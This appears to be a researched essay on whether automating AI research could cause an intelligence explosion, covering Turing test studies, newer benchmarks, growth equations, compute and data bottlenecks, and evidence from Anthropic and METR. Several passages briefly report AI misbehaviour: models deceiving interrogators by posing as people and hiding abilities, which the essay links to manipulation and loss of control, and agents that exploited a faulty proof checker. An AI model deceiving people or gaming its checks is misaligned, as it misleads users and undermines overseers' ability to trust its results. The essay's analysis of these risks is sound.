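The Finnish result is weaker than the length of the games suggests. Judges asked an average of about five questions each, while also answering another judge's questions. The sample was also too small to rule out that people do somewhat better than chance.

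Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, setting no time limit and using a separate series of games between men and women as the benchmark. They barred students and staff from computer science and philosophy, since Turing said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. In 37 games, only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They say it is premature to claim that language models have passed, and suggest short time limits explain the positive results.

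The New Zealand researchers followed Turing's method more closely than anyone else, and they are right that 50 per cent was never his benchmark. But GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its failure is weak evidence about its successors. Time limits can't fully explain the conflicting results, because GPT-4o failed a five-minute test in San Diego with only the basic prompt, while GPT-5 passed a 15-minute test with a persona. The choice of model and its instructions probably account for much of the disagreement. Running the New Zealand protocol with a current model would do more to resolve it than further argument about what Turing meant.

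Machines still do worse when people can hear them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), an experiment with spoken dialogue, human judges judged correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Turing deliberately kept voices out of his game, so this result doesn't mean that machines fail his test, but it does show that their success depends partly on the conversation being typed.

Models have passed the usual version of the test when given suitable instructions and judged by non-experts. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could use expert judges or conversations of an hour or more.

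### A bet with stricter rules

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which Kapor agreed to and which are much harder than those in San Diego. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people. A model that can keep up a persona for eight messages might contradict itself or reveal a suspicious amount of knowledge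 over two hours with someone trying to catch it.

The bet is still open. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning, in answer to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60 per cent. Both forecasts predate the 15-minute and Finnish results, which should have raised them somewhat.

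### Passing the test and improving AI

Even if Kurzweil wins, that wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion is near. The test measures how well a machine imitates people, and a machine can do that well without being good at designing machines.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary program, now called Blockhead, to show that good conversation doesn't logically require intelligence. In a conversation of limited length, each side can type only finitely many sensible things. Block imagined programmers who had stored a sensible reply to every possible sequence of remarks, so that the machine could look up each answer and never say anything foolish. Grant (2022), in a set of teaching slides, quotes his verdict that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Nobody could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations is far too large, but Block's argument only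 needs it to be logically possible.

The San Diego results support a similar point with real machines. ELIZA matches a few patterns in what people type and turns them into questions, yet interrogators judged it human slightly more often than GPT-4o, which can write working programs. If the test measured the skills needed for AI research, the two would not have scored about the same. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning of the sort Turing had in mind. Interrogators mostly made small talk and asked about feelings and experiences, and they judged by style and personality. Bergen says the successful models won by making mistakes as people do.

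The test still provides some evidence about intelligence. The machine has to compete with a real person on any subject the interrogator chooses, and Segersven and Henttonen argue that fluent conversation takes more competence than critics of the test usually allow. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Determined judges would explore many more such gaps in a two-hour interview. Even so, they would be testing whether the machine can pass for a person, and most people can't do AI research, so a pass wouldn't show that the machine can.

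A machine could also set off an intelligence explosion without ever passing the Turing test. Turing himself noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and he asked whether machines might think in a way very different from ours. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because it wouldn't matter if a machine did manage to play the game well. The objection matters a great deal, however, to anyone who treats a machine's failure as evidence that it couldn't set off an intelligence explosion. An interrogator could immediately identify a machine with superhuman mathematical ability by asking it to factor a large number, but wouldn't learn from this whether it could build a better machine.

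To win, a very capable system has to hide some of what it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by a hundred. In the San Diego study, not knowing something was one of the most reliable clues that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators there in 36 per cent of games with the basic prompt and 73 per cent with the persona, although its knowledge of programming was the same in both. Failing the test was therefore never good evidence that a machine lacked the abilities Good's argument depends on.

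John Searle raised a different objection to the test in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. The neuroscience review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain* makes the more modest point that the Turing test observes behaviour and does not measure understanding. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the answer. If the man's rules produced working designs for better computer chips, the chips would be just as fast whether or not he understood them. Searle's argument matters for whether such a machine would have a mind, and perhaps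 for how people should treat it.

The test is more relevant to the claim that people could lose control of AI. Jones describes it as a game about lying, and the models appear to be very good at it. A machine that can pose as a person can manipulate people more easily.

### The tests that replaced it

As it became impossible to tell people from machines by conversation, the debate moved to harder benchmarks. Two of the best known, ARC-AGI-3 and the top tier of FrontierMath, seemed beyond AI's abilities when they were released.

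ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion. Its small interactive puzzles come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper released with the test in March 2026, reported that the best AI system scored about half of one per cent. Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached 30 per cent in July. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the conditions.

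Both of Astra's scores appear in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). They differ because the foundation used two different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and it is the one to compare with earlier results. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. For the model by itself, it is fair to say that more than a third of the benchmark remains. For what a company could do with the model, the higher figure is more relevant, since companies can use whatever harness works best. Machines had previously scored almost nothing on the test, which was evidence that they couldn't do this kind of task at all. Either of Astra's scores overturns that evidence, less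 than six months later.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, lasted a little longer. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

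The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath, and published a corrected set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Some of the early failures may therefore have been caused by errors in the questions, but that can hardly account for a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 98 per cent.

These results don't prove that an intelligence explosion is coming, for much the same reason that passing the Turing test doesn't. Solving mathematics problems with checkable answers is only a small part of research, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. But the results should make people wary of the inference that Floridi and others drew from bad chatbots. Anyone who says superintelligence must be far off because machines fail some test should say what they would conclude if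 a machine passed it next year.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as quoted in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He bases his case on what he thinks the models lack rather than on a single test. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. People and animals build one largely by watching and handling the world, whereas language models learn mainly from text.

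LeCun may well be right about household robots, which still struggle with jobs that a child can do. His objection is weaker for AI research, which needs planning too but happens mostly on computers. It also applies to only one route to advanced AI. LeCun himself is trying to build machines with world models, and if he succeeded, the question of what such machines could do to improve their successors would arise again.

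Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, is more concerned with reliability. He argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that robust AI would have to combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. He still doesn't think machines have reached general intelligence, and Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that he disputed the claim that Astra had.

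This is a better objection than the one based on the Turing test, because unreliability would directly hinder self-improvement. If a research project takes a hundred steps and a machine gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time, unless it can find and correct its own errors. A high average score on short problems can hide this weakness. Longer tasks are more likely to expose it, which is why the research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish.

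## Would self-improvement speed up or run out?

Chalmers's argument depends on each gain in a machine's ability producing a proportionate gain in the next machine, and he had little evidence for this. Economists have since reframed his question in terms of two numbers that researchers can try to estimate. The estimates so far suggest acceleration, but they are based on poor data and leave out several practical obstacles that could slow or stop self-improvement.

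### An equation for research

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy. For AI software it becomes:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. Researchers often measure it by how little computing power a system needs to reach a given standard, so A doubles when the computing power needed halves. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.

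The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time the software's quality doubles. Thorstad's pond, where each fish takes longer to catch than the last, corresponds to a β above 0. When β is above 0, human researchers can keep up a steady rate of improvement only if their numbers keep growing.

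Full automation changes this, because the researchers are then software too. If better software halves the computing power that an artificial researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so E doubles whenever A doubles. The equation then simplifies to:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate here is the percentage improvement per year, and c is a constant. Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

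In this equation, the software improves without limit even when r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. In the earlier example, by contrast, each gain was half the last, so the total could never reach twice the first gain. Any ceiling on the software's improvement would have to come from something outside the equation, such as the laws of physics.

### Seventeen months or twelve years

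*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) used the equation to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

They took λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39. Each time the software doubles in quality, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. After all nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, the software is 512 times better and progress is more than ten times faster than at the start.

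The result is very sensitive to the two exponents. The table adds two cases to the one Chan and colleagues calculated. In all three, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| λ − β | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| −0.39 | 39 months | 150 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes 1.31 times as long as the one before. The software still becomes 512 times better, but this takes more than twelve years, and by then progress is less than a tenth as fast as at the start. Machines do all the research in every row, so automating AI research wouldn't be enough by itself to cause an explosion.

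### How good are the estimates?

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in each of three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). They then compared the growth in papers with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

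All three estimates of r are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and from 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields, so r could easily be below 1 in either of those two.

A paper count is also a crude measure of research. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that largely produced them. The data on software quality are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume constant progress.

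Chan and colleagues point out further problems. The data come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, and some software improvements show their full value only in very large models. The estimates may therefore attribute to software some gains that depended on extra chips, which would make r too high. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

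Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute. Each year between late 2022 and 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending grew about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research effort, these figures imply an r slightly below 1. This method is also flawed, because OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere. But a reasonable change of method is enough to move r from above 1, which implies an explosion, to below 1, which implies that progress fades.

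The λ value of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each researcher became more productive when others joined. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way.

When inputs and outputs have both grown steadily, the data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β and provide little information about either number separately. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99, too low for an explosion, but if λ is really 1, then β is probably nearer 0.72 and r is the same as before. Progress still accelerates, but it takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, it takes about 44 months. An overestimate of λ would therefore weaken the 17-month figure more than the claim that progress would accelerate.

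A λ above 1 gives absurd results when the number of researchers jumps. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Such companies now employ thousands. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times faster, and software would double in quality every twelve minutes. Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, so this jump doesn't appear in it. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that economists designed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, and that it sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

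In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed experiments in which many AI agents worked together on a problem. Adding agents sped up work on many problems, but on harder ones the gains shrank very quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. This suggests a low λ, though Naam admits there are few such experiments. Results from a hundred agents working on one hard problem may also not apply to a hundred teams working on different problems.

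Even a reliable value of r would leave a gap in the argument, because the equation describes AI researchers becoming cheaper and more numerous, whereas Good imagined them becoming more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Chan and colleagues treat a smarter system as equivalent to proportionately more researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could also be too cautious, since one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

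### Can growth reach infinity?

If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' example continued forever, all those after the ninth would together take less than two months, and the software would become infinitely good about 19 months after the start. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and hardly anyone in the field expects it to happen. The usual view is that the equation would fit only for a while.

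The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found that infinite growth is harder to get than the equation suggests. The equation with full automation can also be written as

dA/dt = c × A^p

where p = 1 + λ − β. (Ord uses the letter r for this exponent, so the name p avoids confusion with the ratio above.) If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Chan and colleagues' figures make p equal to 1.39.

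Ord objects that this treats improvement as continuous, when in practice it happens in rounds. A system has to design a successor, and developers have to train it, before the successor can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A finite number of rounds can produce only a finite improvement, however large the gain in each round. If every round took a month and roughly squared the quality of the software, that quality would grow extremely fast but still be finite on any date.

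To reach infinity by a certain date, a system has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which is possible in principle. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a series in which machines double computing speed after two years, then one year, then half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Chalmers later took the same series from Yudkowsky.

Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The rounds therefore have to shrink quickly. If they lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they would become arbitrarily short, but their total length would grow without limit. The gains don't have to grow, so a system that improved by the same amount in each round would reach infinity if its rounds shrank as fast as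 Solomonoff's.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations could shrink to nearly nothing. A system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the model good, so the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months, and new ways of making chips take decades. He finds it more plausible that growth speeds up as machines take over the research, becomes a very fast exponential when the time between generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

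This rules out very little of what people worry about. Ord himself says that ordinary progress at ten times the speed would bring many of the same dangers.

Ord also says that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Growth in some measure of AI ability could rise from 10 per cent one month to 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and keep rising for ever without a singularity, even though the simple equation would suggest that one was coming. For the same reason, an r of 1.4 today is weak evidence of what r will be when the software is 500 times better.

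### Ideas that get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence for diminishing returns in 2020. They found that steady progress in fields such as computer chips, farming and drug development had needed more and more researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, quotes their conclusion that ideas are "getting harder to find" everywhere they looked. It adds that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged.

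The finding is strong evidence that β is above 0, but an explosion is still possible if it is. In Chan and colleagues' example, β is 1.01, so researchers get steadily less productive, but progress still accelerates because their number grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Human research could never work like this, because the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that under full automation, today's improvements in efficiency could produce the same growth in months or years.

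The finding may not apply to research as a whole either. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, draws on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and others. When a product becomes too hard to improve, firms can replace it with a new one with more room for improvement. Progress on each product would slow even if research in general did not. The author worries that effective altruists, who write much of the research on AI risk, rely too heavily on Jones's kind of model, partly because Jones shares their interests.

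Two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, studied AI research itself in autumn 2026. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, summarises their argument that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

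Their evidence is more relevant than evidence from farming because it concerns the right industry, but it doesn't settle whether progress would fade. A rising price shows that returns are diminishing, which Ho and Whitfill's estimates already allow for. The outcome depends on how quickly returns diminish compared with how quickly artificial researchers multiply. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching that threshold.

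### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In a software explosion, the number of artificial researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips, so they might have to wait to test good ideas.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, a company that is short of one input can make do with more of the other. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, a firm with ten taxis and a single shift gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

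Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so artificial researchers could keep progress accelerating without more chips. The other model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. In that model σ is about zero, so extra researchers may achieve little unless the supply of chips also grows. The data on wages and research compute were limited, but the results differ mainly because of the assumption about experiments.

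There are reasons to believe either assumption. Some methods look unimpressive in small models but excellent in large ones. A laboratory that ran only small tests might have missed much of the value of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to predict more. Whitfill and Wu also suggest, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, that with more labour, researchers could design and choose experiments more carefully and so run fewer of them.

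Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case, in which adding researchers always helps somewhat, but helps less if the number of chips doesn't grow. If compute makes up two-thirds of the research effort and the stock of chips is fixed, r falls to a third of its former value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades. This is the most damaging calculation for the prediction that software alone will cause an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues used.

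The lower value of r depends on the assumption that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the same chips could run proportionately more experiments, and r would return to its full value. But if a useful experiment always has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, these efficiency gains would not help, because better software would make the largest models more powerful by the same proportion and experiments would have to keep up with them. The dispute therefore again depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

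Chips also have to run the artificial researchers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute for running AI systems, testing ideas and training new models as separate inputs, and a shortage of any of them can weaken the feedback. A company that used all its chips to run millions of artificial researchers would have none left for their experiments.

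A compute bottleneck could eventually stop progress from accelerating but still allow a large jump first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula and assumes that thinking and experiments are moderately hard to substitute for each other. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that speed, a month would bring two and a half years of today's progress, which is an intelligence explosion by most definitions. There would be no such jump if σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments, were close to zero. Forethought quotes Epoch's view that nobody has a good estimate of σ.

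### Tasks that resist automation

The simple equation assumes that machines do all the research. If people kept a tenth of the work, Thorstad's tenfold limit would apply, but if their share shrank to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. So the effect of a task that is hard to automate depends on how long it stays that way.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. More efficient software makes AI labour cheaper at the tasks it can already do, while more capable software reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra copies of a system are little help with a task that none of them can do, so a company could have explosive growth in artificial labour and still have to wait for its human staff to finish their work. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Growth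 would presumably be less explosive in a model that included both kinds of bottleneck.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once. Advances in one kind speed up others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not prevent this, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

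The result depends heavily on that proviso. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the result, admit that they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold research back. The singularity in the simulation is also the mathematical kind, so Ord's objection about generation times applies. The six-year figure is best read as a sign that progress accelerates strongly under the paper's assumptions, not as a forecast.

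Several of the works discussed here also share an author, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Tom Davidson wrote or helped write four of them, including the one by Chan and colleagues, and Parker Whitfill helped write another three. Both are open about the weaknesses of their estimates.

### Training runs that take months

The largest training runs can now take three months or more. If every new generation of AI requires one, generations can't arrive less than three months apart, and two-week doublings look impossible.

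Doublings could still come faster than rounds, because a single round could produce several. Suppose that Chan and colleagues' equation runs in three-month rounds, and that each improved system starts work only when a round ends. The software would then take ten rounds, or about 30 months, to become 512 times better, compared with 17 months when improvement is continuous. The last round alone would have to improve it fivefold. A fixed round length rules out infinite growth and causes a considerable delay, but progress still accelerates.

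Developers can also avoid waiting by training a finished model further or giving it better tools, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson think such gains could progressively speed up both training runs and experiments. Companies might instead use the savings to train larger models and keep the runs as long as before, as they could today. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

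### Running out of data

Language models have learned mainly from text on the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People can also write worked examples for a model to copy, but they may have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

An obvious solution to a shortage of training data is to let models produce their own. The usual objection is that a model trained on its own output gets worse, which researchers call model collapse. For example, a model might mention a rare disease in one of every thousand answers about rashes. If its successor learns from 500 of the first model's answers, the disease may not appear in them, in which case the successor will never mention it. After several generations, only the common answers are left.

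Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a more general version of the objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. If a model learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, the best it can do is copy the predecessor exactly. Any difference is accidental, and nothing in the process makes it an improvement. Having the model score its own answers doesn't solve this, since a rising score may only mean that the model has become more self-consistent.

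This is correct, so a model couldn't become superintelligent simply by reading its own writing. But Zenil and colleagues don't claim that synthetic data are always harmful. A model can learn from its own attempts if something outside it separates the good ones from the bad. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, and experiments can do it in science. People needn't be involved, and the share of outside information can shrink towards zero over successive generations, as long as its corrections keep adding up.

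The title of their paper adds that self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". They define symbolic model synthesis by what a system does, so it doesn't require a completely different kind of AI. A neural network qualifies if it builds explicit structures such as programs or equations and tests them. They also say that developers have already built some of this into systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which makes their condition much less of an obstacle than the title suggests.

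Developers already train models for mathematics and programming on attempts that a computer has checked. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change training code, run it and measure whether the new model learns faster. The agents that exploited a faulty proof checker showed that the measurement has to be hard to cheat. Checks in biology are slower and more expensive, since cells need time to grow and patients to recover. If data were the main limit, machines could be far ahead of people in software and mathematics while their progress in medicine still depended on clinical trials.

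## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The equations above describe a company whose machines do all the research. No such company exists yet, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and carry out some research tasks with little supervision. The best outside evidence suggests that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and that its use of AI is probably the main reason. This estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic has not published most of the data behind it. Even if it is right, a doubled pace of progress falls far short of an intelligence explosion.

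A year earlier, the sceptic El Louadi (2025) could write in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's paper, there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. According to El Louadi, self-improvement experiments had made modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off, and human researchers had conceived every major advance in AI design. He also argued that progress was getting more expensive. Yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

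The comparison with MMLU is weak, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and the best models were already close to that. The rest was a fair account of the public record in November 2025. But his data ended with the third quarter of that year, and most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research is newer.

### How much of the work machines do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that the company has approved and added to its shared programs, so the figure excludes any of Claude's code that was discarded. Each contributor also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

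Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tries to measure how much of the whole job Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1 per cent. Claude leads a piece of work if it completes the work by itself with only high-level human supervision, though a person may have chosen the question.

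Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. The models might overrate Claude's independence, but a constant bias would inflate both figures, so it could hardly explain such a steep rise. A bigger problem is that Claude's share of the work can grow without the important research moving any faster. For example, a researcher might let Claude run fifty minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, which would increase Claude's share of the work but might achieve very little.

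OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*, which said that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. It can save researchers time, but it often needs their help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

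### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon is an outside measure of the same trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how it works. Most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, and scores on one can't be compared with scores on the next. METR therefore combined several sets of tasks and measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. The tasks range from single steps in a programmer's job, which take one to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

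METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In METR's early measurements, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is roughly a 3.3-fold increase each year. The January figures showed it doubling every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are closer to every four months.

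A company can't rely on a model with a horizon of several hours to complete an afternoon's work. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon fell to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Long research projects need the higher success rate, unless somebody can easily spot the failures and try again.

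METR can no longer measure the best systems reliably. It estimates a system's horizon, the length of task at which the system fails half the time. This requires plenty of tasks that the system fails, and METR has few that take people longer than about 16 hours. Above that length, a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. METR therefore reported only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to the lack of data.

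Longer horizons also don't show that AI is improving itself. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. On that view, recent growth was fast largely because companies quickly expanded their use of a method they had spent little on before, which people could have done without any help from Claude.

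### What eight times the code is worth

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half spent on coding and half on choosing the question, planning experiments and interpreting the results. If Claude does 80 per cent of the coding instantly, the project takes 60 hours and the researcher works about 1.7 times as fast. If checking Claude's code takes ten hours, the speedup falls to about 1.4 times. Even if Claude did all the coding instantly and perfectly, the researcher would only work twice as fast. Automating 80 per cent of the coding would make research five times faster only if research consisted entirely of coding.

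This example assumes that the researcher does the same project as before. In practice, people who can get code almost for free find new uses for it, such as testing ten versions of an idea when they would once have tested two. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to allow for this with a standard economic formula:

growth in a researcher's output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding)

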